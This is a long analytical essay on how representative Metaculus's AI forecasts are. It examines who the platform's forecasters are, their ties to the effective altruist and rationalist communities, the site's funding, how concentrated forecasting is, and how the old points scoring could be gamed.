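# Who forecasts on Metaculus and how representative its AI forecasts are

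## What Metaculus publishes and what "representative" could mean

Metaculus is a public website where volunteers assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Two scientists started it in 2015, and it is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Anyone can register and forecast without staking money. *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform* (Lehmann, 2025) reports more than two million forecasts from thousands of active users on over ten thousand questions. The subjects range from elections and epidemics to the level of Italy's gas storage.

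Artificial intelligence is one of Metaculus's main subjects, and its AI forecasts reach people who have never visited the site. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Metaculus community expected a weak form of general AI in January 2026, and that about a year earlier it had expected October 2042. The report mentioned that Metaculus is open to anyone, but gave readers very little information about who had made the forecast.

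### From a slider to a published number

Metaculus staff write many of the questions. Any logged-in user can propose others, which moderators select and edit. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that the site's administrators later use to decide the answer.

Metaculus users answer a yes/no question by dragging a slider to a probability, which they can change until the question closes. One such question is "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus showed a 1% chance, from 168 forecasters. That percentage is the community prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site excludes bots from the community prediction by default and hides it for a while after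 a question opens so that early forecasts don't influence later ones. Until November 2024, the site also maintained a second aggregate, the Metaculus prediction, which gave more weight to forecasters with better records.

On a date question, the user forecasts by shaping a curve along a timeline. One slider sets the position of the peak, and others set the curve's shape. The user can blend up to five such curves. The area under the resulting curve between two dates is the user's probability that the event will happen between them. If the timeline has an open end, the user can also put some probability beyond it.

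The best-known AI question is of this kind: "When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?" It opened in August 2020 and closes at the end of 2199. A single unified system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, write working programs and show robotic skill. In the Turing test, judges ask hard questions and may send images and audio, and the system passes if they cannot tell it from a person. The play-money market Manifold hosts a copy, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which settles by the same criteria.

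In the second half of 2026, about 1,900 people had forecast on the Metaculus question, and Metaculus gave a median of 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The combined curve puts a quarter of its probability before that range and a quarter after it. The range describes the combined curve, not the spread of opinion among the 1,900 forecasters. If they had all drawn the same wide curve, the range would be just as wide even though they agreed. The headline figures are therefore not enough to show whether the forecasters hold the same spread of views as some other group.

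The median also moves a good deal, so a quoted median needs a date. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, trace it from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had an even earlier median of April 2030, with 1,499 forecasters.

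A forecast also has to be read with its question's definition. An easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), had a median of September 2027 when the harder one had a median of November 2030. Sarma and colleagues point out that a platform has to pick criteria that somebody can check, which makes the definition narrower and easier to meet. They think this probably makes platform dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions. The robotics requirement pushes dates later, since a system could do every kind of desk work and still fail it.

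### How it differs from a market and from a survey

Metaculus asks forecasters for probabilities and combines them, although people often call it a prediction market. On a prediction market, participants buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability, so a trader with more money can move it further. Gaia Dempsey, then Metaculus's chief executive, rejected the comparison in a 2023 essay for Metaculus, arguing that markets reward profit while her platform rewards accuracy over many predictions. Many Metaculus tournaments do carry cash prizes, and the company pays some top forecasters for policy work. But ordinary users forecast out of interest and for a score and a rank, and they may wait years for the score on a question that stays open into the 2030s or beyond.

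An expert survey starts with a list of people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed researchers who had published in top AI venues. AI Impacts, the project behind the survey, offered payment for taking part and reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. Those who replied may differ from the 85% who did not, but the size of the missing group is known. Metaculus has no such list, and anyone with an internet connection is eligible to forecast, so a response rate can't be calculated.

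Surveys have weaknesses too. Grace and her colleagues asked their respondents about the same future in two ways. The median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years. Survey respondents also answer only once, while Metaculus users can revise their forecasts the day a new model comes out.

### Self-selection

Self-selection means that people decide for themselves whether to take part and which questions to answer, so those who answer may differ from those who do not. On Metaculus, a person first has to find the site and care enough to register, then picks from thousands of questions. As a result, forecaster counts differ widely between questions. The AGI date question had drawn about 1,900 people, while a companion question on deaths from infectious disease five years after AGI had drawn 14. Lehmann studied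 a set of questions on exchange rates and found that 61 people had made all 2,453 forecasts, but had no further information about who they were.

None of this necessarily distorts a forecast. If people answer the AGI question because they like puzzles, and liking puzzles is unrelated to when they expect AGI, the median will be about the same as if they had been chosen at random. But the median can be skewed if people's reasons for taking part are related to their answers. Someone who expects AGI within ten years and worries about it has much more reason to spend an evening forecasting it than someone who thinks it is two centuries away. If that pattern holds, the median will be earlier than it would be in a wider group, and adding more volunteers of the same kind will not correct it.

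### Representative of whom?

A group is representative of a population when it has the same spread of views as that population. The word is meaningless unless the population is named, and people arguing about Metaculus often switch between three different populations.

Metaculus's AI forecasts could be representative of three groups. The broadest is the general public. The second is AI researchers, whom Grace and her colleagues surveyed. The third is skilled forecasters, who may know little about AI but have a record of accuracy. The best known of these are superforecasters, people identified by their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, originally those of the Good Judgment Project. Metaculus has its own paid Pro Forecasters, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* separates them from the community prediction, which includes everyone.

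The three populations disagree. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel puts the same questions to AI experts (a category that includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists), superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the spring 2026 round. For one question, participants forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public, so no single crowd's median could have matched all three. A crowd with a median of 2030 would have matched the experts, but that would be weak evidence that the two groups had a similar spread of views, and even weaker evidence that they reasoned alike.

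### Three ways to read the AI numbers

People who quote Metaculus on AI tend to treat its forecasts as the wisdom of an independent crowd, as expert opinion, or as the view of one particular community. Each assumption has testable consequences.

Metaculus itself gives the crowd reading, in which each forecaster has separate information and biases, and the biases largely cancel in a large group. Suppose 1,900 people guess a date and each is typically off by ten years in a random direction. Their average will typically be off by about three months. But if they all also lean five years too early, the average will be about five years too early, however many more people join. Metaculus acknowledges in a parenthesis that the cancelling works provided that the whole group is not biased in the same way. So if the crowd reading is right, the forecasters should come from varied backgrounds, no small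 set of them should dominate, and they should form their estimates without relying much on each other's. Their errors on AI questions should also be mixed, with some forecasts too early and some too late.

If the community prediction represents expert opinion, one would expect the crowd to include many forecasters who work on AI, or at least many with strong records. One would also expect the prediction to be close to surveys of AI researchers whenever the definitions match. Who is in the crowd matters far more than its size. "Expert" can mean someone who is skilled at forecasting or someone who knows machine learning, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

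On the community reading, Metaculus mainly reports what two overlapping communities think. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good, and part of it prioritizes risks from AI. The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers around the websites LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten, who share an interest in probabilistic reasoning and often in AI risk. If this reading is right, Metaculus forecasters should arrive through a few shared channels, and their AI forecasts should resemble what the same people say elsewhere but differ from what researchers and the public say. The difference should also be larger on AI than on Italian gas storage, about which no community has a settled outlook.

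Sarma and colleagues say that forecasting platforms may lean towards "particular technologists", but they give no count of users. Metaculus lists effective altruism among its primary focus areas, alongside health and geopolitics. This is consistent with forecasters coming disproportionately from the effective altruism community, but it doesn't establish that they do, because the list is an editorial choice and provides little evidence about who answers the questions.

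Each reading can be partly true. A tight-knit community can include experts, and its members can still make independent mistakes on most subjects. A forecast of early AGI doesn't show whether the crowd is well-informed or like-minded, since either kind of crowd could produce it.

### Representative and accurate are different things

A representative group has views similar to the population's, but its forecasts may still be inaccurate. A perfect random sample of the public, for example, would share the public's mistakes. A narrow group can be more accurate if whatever makes it narrow, such as close attention to the subject, also makes it better informed.

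The recent record on AI has examples of both. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers, all with papers at top conferences, estimated when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar award. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, with a computer-checked proof. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares that miss with 18 months of other forecasts and finds that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. The leaders of AI companies were only a little too optimistic, even though they are a very unrepresentative group with a large financial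 stake in the answer. Their success deserves some caution, since people who always say "soon" will look good whenever progress is fast.

Accuracy on one subject also doesn't guarantee accuracy on another. On the exchange-rate questions, Lehmann compared the Metaculus prediction with a random walk, a simple model that takes today's rate and adds chance movements of the usual size. He used the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome, on which lower is better and a constant 50% earns 0.25. The crowd scored 0.0725 and the random walk 0.0421, so the forecasters did much better than a constant 50% but worse than a formula anyone could have run at the time. Because there were only 13 questions, 12 of which resolved "no", the result is weak evidence about the platform as a whole.

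The AGI date question has not resolved, so its median forecast cannot yet be checked against an outcome. Any evidence for trusting that median has to come from questions that have resolved, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

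## Who the forecasters are and how they come to the site

Metaculus shows how many people have forecast on each question, but almost nothing about who they are. Orr (2025) studied forecasts of when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia in *On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts*. Orr had 401 usable forecasts from 39 people in a Metaculus tournament and could follow how each person's estimate changed over the weeks. Orr could not tell whether a forecaster was an epidemiologist or a physics student, because the platform collects no demographic data on its forecasters, and also had no summary of their past accuracy.

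Orr puts the whole community at about 15,000 people, a figure that seems to date from around 2022. It is now too low, since a single contest in early 2025 drew more registrations. The statement about demographic data fits ordinary accounts, but Metaculus has learned more about some contest entrants, such as which countries they came from and which of them were undergraduates, and it has also run surveys.

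### The site's own surveys

Metaculus has surveyed its users at least twice. In March 2023 a staff member posting as ChristianWilliams announced the first user survey in nearly three years, which would put the previous one in 2020. Anyone who had made predictions, used forecasts or read analyses on the site could take it, so some respondents may never have made a forecast.

On 27 April, the same employee, under the username christian (2023), posted *Sharing Metaculus Community Survey Results*, a short summary with a link to a file. The takeaways Metaculus picked out are about features. Users wanted multiple-choice questions and a new way of recognising accuracy. They liked conditional pairs, in which a forecaster estimates how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't. The summary doesn't give the number of respondents, the response rate, or any information on age, sex, country,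 occupation or attachment to EA or the rationalist community. If the file has such figures, nobody seems to have quoted them since. Even less information is available on the 2020 survey.

Even a full set of answers might not have represented Metaculus's forecasters, because of where Metaculus looked for respondents. christian posted the same invitation on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and it also appeared on the Alignment Forum, where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people intend. People who came from those pages are more likely than the average user to identify with EA or to worry about AI. If the survey had found that, say, 40% of respondents were effective altruists, the share among forecasters could still have been much lower.

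### Clues from the Astral Codex Ten contests

The nearest substitute comes from a yearly prediction contest in which Scott Alexander asks readers of his blog, Astral Codex Ten, to put probabilities on dozens of events in the coming year. Alexander collected the forecasts for 2022 and 2023 himself, along with answers to personal questions, and Metaculus became the host in 2024. The entrants in those two earlier years therefore came through the blog, and many may never have had a Metaculus account.

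The 2022 contest had 508 entrants. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) compares the scores of liberals and conservatives, older and younger entrants, and LessWrong users and non-users, and finds no reliable differences. The post doesn't give the sizes of these groups. But the LessWrong comparison was possible only if a fair number of entrants did not use the site, so even this crowd was wider than the core rationalist readership.

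Seven people shared the top five places: a forecasting researcher at Amazon, two people who work in finance, a manual labourer who had dropped out of high school, a geography student, a consultant, and an economist on Oslo's city council. Three said they had never forecast before. People a little further down had closer ties to EA and AI risk. An analyst at AI Impacts came 8th. Peter Wildeford, then co-chief executive of the EA research organisation Rethink Priorities and already one of the top forecasters on Metaculus, came 20th. High scorers are a poor sample of entrants, though, because their places depended on accuracy and luck.

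The 2023 contest was much bigger, with about 3,300 people in its main round. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that 56 participants were superforecasters. There were 12 the year before, so superforecasters made up roughly one in fifty entrants in both years. If Metaculus draws on the same pool, a typical forecaster there is an interested amateur. The main-round winners whom Alexander could identify were a doctoral student in computer science, a lawyer and a trainee surgeon. A second round allowed unlimited research and use of other people's forecasts. Most of its winners were forecasting veterans, and one of them, a psychologist in Israel, had started on Metaculus a few years earlier.

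Alexander released the 2023 entries as a public file, which contains far more information about the entrants than Metaculus has published about its users. Rethink Priorities' *Other suggested sections*, a page of working notes, uses the file's columns for forecasting experience, superforecaster status, academic degree and maths scores to weight each entrant. Jordan Breffle's *ACX 2023 prediction contest* (2024) is an app for exploring the same data.

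The file is easy to misread. Breffle's app used the Brier score, so a positive correlation meant worse forecasts. Before Breffle explained this, one reader in the comments at Astral Codex Ten saw positive correlations between conservative views and the scores and concluded that conservatives had forecast best. The same reader thought that the vast majority of entrants had rated Donald Trump 1 or 2 and took this to mean dislike. That was about the closest anyone in the discussion came to counting entrants by political view. A proper tabulation of the file would be easy and useful, but it would describe people who entered a blog's contest in January 2023, not the people behind the AGI median.

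### Readers, effective altruists and superforecasters

Larger surveys cover the communities that might supply Metaculus with forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) covers 5,981 readers, about 5,500 of whom agreed to have their answers published. The following year's survey asked readers about existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 17% were extremely worried, 26% somewhat worried, 22% neutral, 22% not very worried and 13% not worried at all.

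A crowd of only Astral Codex Ten readers would still disagree about AI risk, with 43% on the worried side and 35% on the other. The answers also concern worry, while the best-known Metaculus question is about when AGI will arrive, and someone can expect AGI by 2030 without worrying about it. The same comparison includes figures from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, in which 68% were somewhat or extremely worried. That question was about AI taking over jobs, so the higher figure doesn't show that the public is more worried about AI risk than the blog's readers.

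Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* describes the effective altruism (EA) community. Of the 2,166 valid responses, 71% were from men, 76% from white people and 82% from people aged 34 or younger. The median respondent got involved in EA at 24. Most people in the EA movement may never have made a forecast on Metaculus, so these figures may not describe the site's forecasters, even though the stereotype of an online forecaster is also a young man.

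Superforecasters are a useful contrast because other people selected them. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), the Good Judgment Project ranked its forecasters at the end of each season by Brier score or, if they had traded on a prediction market, by earnings. Seasons lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions each. The project's forecasters had volunteered, so self-selection played a part there too, but the superforecaster label depends on a result that anyone can check.

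*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gave the same 200 questions to superforecasters and to members of the public, and reported a separate median for each group. Metaculus, by contrast, combines the answers of superforecasters and first-time visitors in the same median.

### The founders' other organisations

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, is one of the scientists who started Metaculus. In 2014 he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. Silicon Flatirons' *Anthony Aguirre* lists him as the institute's executive director. Filan (2025) interviewed him about both organisations and introduced the institute through its work on the EU's AI Act and its open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

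The Future of Life Institute gave Metaculus some of its earliest publicity. In January 2016, soon after the launch, *Predicting the Future (of Life)* (Aguirre, 2016) introduced the site to the institute's readers. The institute later had Aguirre on its podcast to talk about how society could get better at predicting the future. The other guest was Andrew Critch, a researcher on leave from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, also started LessWrong. People who followed these outlets were already interested in catastrophic risk, and they were among the first to hear about Metaculus.

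It's plausible that many early users came this way, but nobody has published a count. A founder's opinions are even weaker evidence, because forecasters can enter any number they like. If forecasters had simply adopted a campaign group's alarm, their median on the question about human extinction after AGI would probably be higher than 1%. However, that figure is itself flawed evidence, because no forecaster could collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

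### Who pays for the site

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large funder with close ties to effective altruism. It lists five grants to Metaculus, totaling about $11.9 million. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds many of Open Philanthropy's grants, gives the dates of the three largest Metaculus grants.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Probably July 2019 | $100,000 | AI forecasting tournament |
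| May 2022 | $5,500,000 | Platform and services |
| April 2023 | $3,000,000 | Platform |
| April 2024 | $2,750,000 | Platform |
| No date listed | $532,400 | Tournaments comparing language models with people |

The first date is inferred from Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, which mentions support in July 2019; the $100,000 grant is the only one on the list that fits. The same page says the $5.5 million was for better planning tools in areas such as "mitigating extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens". Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2023)* places the next grant within Open Philanthropy's work on global catastrophic risks, and Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* again names AI and pandemics as subjects for more accurate forecasting. Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Forecasting Tournaments* lists the grant for comparing language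 models with people under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

Metaculus had at least one other EA-linked funder, the FTX Future Fund. According to *Forecasting Our World in Data*, the fund gave Metaculus a grant in 2022 for a series of questions about long-run measures of human progress. The fund was the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and gave heavily to EA causes until the exchange collapsed later that year.

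This support may be shrinking. In February 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* announced that the organisation was winding down its Forecasting Fund. Coefficient Giving is keeping the fund's page online as a record until the end of 2026, and reports there that it uses forecasting in its own decisions. So it was interested in Metaculus partly because it wanted forecasts to plan with, which gave it good reason to prefer accurate forecasts over ones that confirmed its opinions.

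Funding can still affect who forecasts. When a funder that cares about AI pays for AI tournaments and better tools, the site has more AI questions, and people who care about AI have more reason to come. Forecasters are still free to answer as they choose, and a grant to the company is no evidence that its users share the funder's priorities.

One critic thinks that forecasting's funders and users come from the same culture. *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, an EA Forum post by a former top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimates that EA funders have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. It argues that the funding continues because forecasting has become a cultural habit among effective altruists and rationalists, who enjoy a game in which they can be right when others are wrong. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which also depends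 on such grants, replied that forecasts had informed important decisions, though many of the details were confidential. The critic is an insider, and the description of the community's tastes is credible. But it describes only what effective altruists like to do, and Metaculus could have thousands of users who have never heard of them.

### Where Metaculus looks for people

Metaculus advertises steadily to both communities. Its employee Christian Williams has posted on LessWrong about new site features, tournaments, a series of "Forecast Friday" events in the spring of 2023, and an Astral Codex Ten readers' meetup in Florida. On the EA Forum, the company advertised jobs on a new team for AI forecasting and reposted its long update of early 2025 as a resource for people interested in taking part.

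Metaculus describes its forecasting community as "often inspired by altruistic causes", a description that is broader than effective altruism (EA) and could apply to most volunteers. Donations of prize money are somewhat firmer evidence of a link to EA. Metaculus reports that its users gave $21,966 of their winnings to EA-aligned funds and charities between January 2023 and August 2025, so at least some successful forecasters were comfortable with EA giving. The sum is small, less than $700 a month, and excludes any gifts to other charities and any winnings that people kept.

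Of the ten charities that received the most money, five work on global health and poverty and three on animal welfare. Only the Long-Term Future Fund, which came first, and the Center on Long-Term Risk focus mainly on the long-run future, including AI. A forecaster can therefore be an effective altruist and care far more about global health or animal welfare than about AGI.

Metaculus has also hosted questions about effective altruism itself, such as how many posts the EA Forum would get in 2020 and how many people will take the EA survey in 2030. Metaculus lists between 18 and 32 forecasters for each of these questions. If the site were full of committed effective altruists, the questions might have attracted more forecasters, though they are of limited interest even to insiders.

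### The contest as a way in

The Astral Codex Ten contest is the clearest path from the rationalist community to the site. Since Metaculus became its host, Astral Codex Ten readers who want to take part have had to make an account and use the same forecasting tools as everyone else. For 2025 the organisers raised the prize pool from $2,500 to $10,000. According to Metaculus (2025), the contest had drawn over 3,000 forecasters by early February, about double the previous year's turnout. The final ranking had 2,975 places, a few of which went to bots.

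Some of the 3,000 entrants must have been regular Metaculus users already, so the number of new recruits was lower. Wildeford, the winner, had been among the site's best forecasters for years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) introduces him as a leader at two EA organisations, Rethink Priorities and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Alexander did not know any of the next four finishers and invited them to get in touch.

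The ACX/Metaculus contest leads entrants directly to AI questions. Metaculus lists AI among the 2025 topics, alongside American politics, international relations and culture. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026), readers of the blog suggested all the 2026 questions, and the best suggestions won up to $700. Readers therefore influenced the subjects of that contest as well as the answers.

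Some entrants also forecast elsewhere on the site. The blogger behind Entropic Thoughts finished a set of forecasts for the 2026 contest and in the same season returned to the Metaculus Cup, one of the platform's regular tournaments. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how many entrants do both.

### Students, Brazilians and epidemiology

The biggest intake on record came from a forecasting contest that Metaculus held with Bridgewater Associates, a large American investment firm, in February 2025. Bridgewater has run the contest with Metaculus since 2024, partly to find people to hire. For this second contest, Metaculus offered $25,000 in prizes and a chance of work at the firm, opened entry worldwide and set up a separate leaderboard for undergraduates. More than 17,000 people from over 100 countries registered, more than ten times as many as the year before.

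An undergraduate who wants a job in finance has a very different reason to forecast from someone who worries about AI. The two groups may overlap, and the 2022 winners suggest that plenty of Astral Codex Ten readers also work in finance. Registration is also a weak sign of activity. Metaculus reported the 17,000 registrations the day after the contest opened, when many of those people could hardly have forecast on anything but the practice questions.

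Metaculus has also tried to reach forecasters in other languages. It added automatic translation into Spanish, Portuguese, Czech and Chinese when it rewrote the site in 2024. It worked with the journalist Kiko Llaneras of the Spanish newspaper *El País* on questions about elections around the world and planned a Spanish-first competition for February 2025. It also developed a tournament in Portuguese with a technology journalist in Rio de Janeiro. The tournament had only $1,500 in prizes, but it coincided with the arrival of thousands of Brazilian forecasters within a few days.

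Public-health and academic partners bring in other people, though in smaller numbers. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention included combined Metaculus probabilities in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory season. Eight paid Pro Forecasters supplied detailed analysis for that project, so it relied partly on people Metaculus had already picked. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, planned to ask 500 academics the same questions as the Metaculus crowd. Volunteers run about 40 small "communities" on the site, including ones for university teams and college forecasting courses.

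### Do the newcomers forecast on AI?

Metaculus has not published figures on what contest entrants do afterward, but forecaster counts give a rough upper limit on how many went on to the AGI date question. That question had 1,499 forecasters in early 2025 and gained around 400 more by the second half of 2026, after the Bridgewater contest, the Brazilian tournament and the 2025 Astral Codex Ten contest. Even if all 400 had come through the Bridgewater contest, they would be only about 2% of its registrants.

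This estimate could be somewhat off. The count of 1,499 may already include a few people who signed up for a contest in the first days of February, and newcomers may have preferred AI questions with earlier deadlines. But only a large error would change the conclusion that the great majority of the 17,000 did not go on to forecast the date of AGI. The contest's reach across 100 countries is therefore very weak evidence of who made that forecast.

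The same limit applies to the other intakes. At most 400 of the 2,975 places in the 2025 Astral Codex Ten ranking could belong to people who joined the AGI question after the contest. Unlike the other newcomers, these people had AI questions in the contest itself, and many had been reading about AI on the blog for years. They would therefore be more likely to have a date for AGI already in mind.

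### How large the overlap might be

Nobody can currently give a reliable estimate of the share of Metaculus forecasters who belong to the EA or rationalist communities. The founders' connections, the grants, the forum posts and the yearly contest make it likely that the share is far higher than the near-zero share in the general public, but the same evidence is compatible with a share of 10% or of 60%.

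Much of the confusion comes from mixing up the share of effective altruists who use Metaculus with the share of Metaculus users who are effective altruists. The first may be fairly large because forecasting is popular among effective altruists, but the second depends on how many other people use the site. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people from the two communities forecast there. They would be about 7% of Orr's 15,000 forecasters, or about 3% if another 17,000 contest entrants were added and all of them were new. But if all 1,000 had answered the AGI question, they would be more than half of its 1,900 forecasters.

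Counting accounts is therefore a poor way to judge who is behind any single forecast, and it is worse if a few people make most of the forecasts. The well-known names on the leaderboards have closer ties to EA than the thousands of students who registered for a job contest. The EA share may be tiny on a question about Brazilian politics, while it could be the majority on a question about the date of AGI.

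Metaculus could easily narrow the range by asking forecasters on its main AI questions how they found the site, whether they identify with either community and whether they work on AI. A general survey of users would help less, since most respondents might never have forecast on an AI question. Some of the 1,900 made their AGI forecasts years ago and may no longer visit the site, and those still active enough to reply would probably be the most enthusiastic.

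## How much of the forecasting a small core does

Everyone in a Metaculus Cup faces the same questions over the same few months, so a Cup is useful for comparing how much people take part. Core forecasters are the small share of users who forecast on a large share of questions. In the table, the threshold is more than 75% of the Cup's questions.

| Cup | Entrants | Core forecasters | Core as share of entrants |
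|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 | 9.3% |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 | 7.8% |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 | 4.8% |

The number of entrants more than doubled between the fall and spring Cups, but almost all of the growth came from people who answered fewer than three-quarters of the questions. The core grew by only 12 people. The number of entrants is therefore a poor guide to how many people forecast consistently.

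These counts don't give the core's share of the forecasts. If the 51 core forecasters of summer 2025 each answered 80% of the questions, a typical question would have had about 41 of them. If the other 500 entrants answered one question in ten on average, it would also have had about 50 others, and the core would have been nearly half of the crowd. If the others answered one in four, there would have been about 125 of them, and the core would have been a quarter of the crowd.

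Core forecasters also seem to have taken all the top places. Metaculus entered a bot in each of these Cups, and the bots came 37th, 23rd and 33rd, both overall and among core forecasters alone. Unless Metaculus reused the overall ranks for the core group, everyone who beat the bots had forecast on more than 75% of the questions.

### Forecasts per person

Orr's data on the Omicron wave show that people were similarly uneven in how often they forecast. Before a small final exclusion, the data included 403 forecasts by 39 people, with a mean of 10.3 each and a median of 3. At least 20 people therefore made three or fewer forecasts, for a total of at most 60, so the other 19 made at least 343, or 85% of the total. The standard deviation was 16, which is possible only if at least one person made more than 35 forecasts.

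Most of these forecasts were revisions. The tournament asked about the peak in three rounds, so the median person could have answered once per round and never changed an answer. A forecast on Metaculus stands until the forecaster changes it, so a person who revises an answer fifty times still has only one standing forecast on that question, although the community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts. Answering hundreds of questions therefore gives a person wider influence on the site than revising one answer hundreds of times.

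The best available count for AI questions comes from Metaculus's 2023 review of all the AI questions that had resolved by then. On 64 yes/no questions, 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts, or about 5 each. On 88 numeric questions, where the answer is a quantity or a date, 1,114 users had made 13,683, or about 12 each. These counts include any revisions, so the average user answered at most about 8% of the yes/no questions and 14% of the numeric ones. The numeric questions had about half as many users but more forecasts, perhaps because drawing a probability curve puts off casual visitors.

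Users could average five forecasts each whether the forecasting was spread evenly or concentrated in a small group. If all 2,052 users had made about five each, the most active tenth would have made a tenth of the total. If nine-tenths of the users had made only two each, the other 205 would have had to make about 6,800, or 33 each, to produce the same average. That would be 65% of the total. A median would help to distinguish these cases, but Metaculus did not give one.

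There seems to be no public figure for the share of forecasts that the top 1% or 10% of Metaculus users make, on AI questions or overall, and no newer public data on individual users apart from the Cup counts. According to the introduction to *iqisa: a library for handling forecasting datasets*, a piece of research software, Metaculus keeps individual forecasts private but gives them to researchers on request. Anyone with that data could quite easily calculate the core's share.

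### Good Judgment Open and PredictionBook

Better figures exist for Good Judgment Open, a public site where volunteers also choose which questions to answer. For *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020) collected 426,909 predictions by 23,530 people there, an average of 18 each. They kept only forecasts with a written explanation in English, and only people who had made at least five of these, which left 55,099 forecasts by 2,284 people. Of these people, 8% had made more than 50 forecasts and the rest averaged 10.3, so the 8%, about 180 people, made roughly 60% of the forecasts.

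The imbalance across the whole site may well have been greater, since this sample leaves out everyone who wrote fewer than five explanations. Metaculus has different scoring and different users, so its core could be larger or smaller. But the example shows that a crowd can have an unremarkable average even when one person in twelve does most of the forecasting.

Most of the heaviest forecasters on Good Judgment Open ranked in the middle for accuracy. Zong and colleagues scored people by their average accuracy, adjusted for how hard their questions were. Only 20 of the top 500 and 14 of the bottom 500 had made 50 or more forecasts, so roughly 150 heavy forecasters were in between. This is partly because luck affects an average over six forecasts much more than one over 200.

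Revisions were even more concentrated on PredictionBook, a smaller site where people record predictions about their own lives as well as world events. In one dataset, a single user made 34% of the 9,230 updates, and the three most active updaters made 51%. Rethink Priorities, which studied forecasts from both PredictionBook and Metaculus, found that overconfidence was very common among newer or less dedicated predictors. It had no data on individual Metaculus users, so the update figures and the comparison between users come only from PredictionBook.

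### The old points system

Until late 2023, Metaculus ranked people by a running total of points, and forecasting on more questions was the surest way to raise it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula for a yes/no question:

points = a × L + b × B

L compares the forecast with a coin flip. It equals log₂(p / 0.5), where p is the probability the user gave to what happened, so a forecast of 50% gives 0 and certainty about the right answer gives 1. B is the result of a bet against every other forecaster and lies between −2 and 2. With N forecasters, the weight a is 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30) and the weight b is 30 log₂(1 + N/30). For example, a is 60 and b is 30 with 30 forecasters, and both are 90 with 210, so users could earn more points on popular questions. Metaculus averaged the points over the time the question was open and gave no points for the time before a user's first forecast.

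Suppose there are 100 questions with 30 forecasters each. Everyone forecasts 80% on every question, and 80 of the 100 events happen. A newcomer enters 80% on every question as soon as it opens, without reading any of them. The bets add nothing to the newcomer's score because everyone agrees. The newcomer scores 60 × log₂(1.6), or about 41 points, for each event that happens and 60 × log₂(0.4), or about −79 points, for each one that doesn't. The total is around 1,670 points.

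Suppose a specialist studies ten of the questions and puts 99% on the right answer every time. On each question, the specialist earns 59 points from the first part of the formula and fewer than 60 from the bets, so fewer than 1,200 points in all. The specialist therefore ranks below the newcomer, who has contributed no information.

Users could also gain points from the bets whatever happened. A user at 40% might face one rival at 20% and another at 60%. If the event happens, the user wins 0.8 from the rival at 20% and loses 0.4 to the one at 60%. If it doesn't, the user loses 0.2 to the rival at 20% and wins 0.6 from the one at 60%. Before scaling, the user gains 0.4 either way by forecasting between the two rivals. In one example that users discussed in 2021, copying the community's 45% earned 29 points if the answer was no and 1 point if it was yes.

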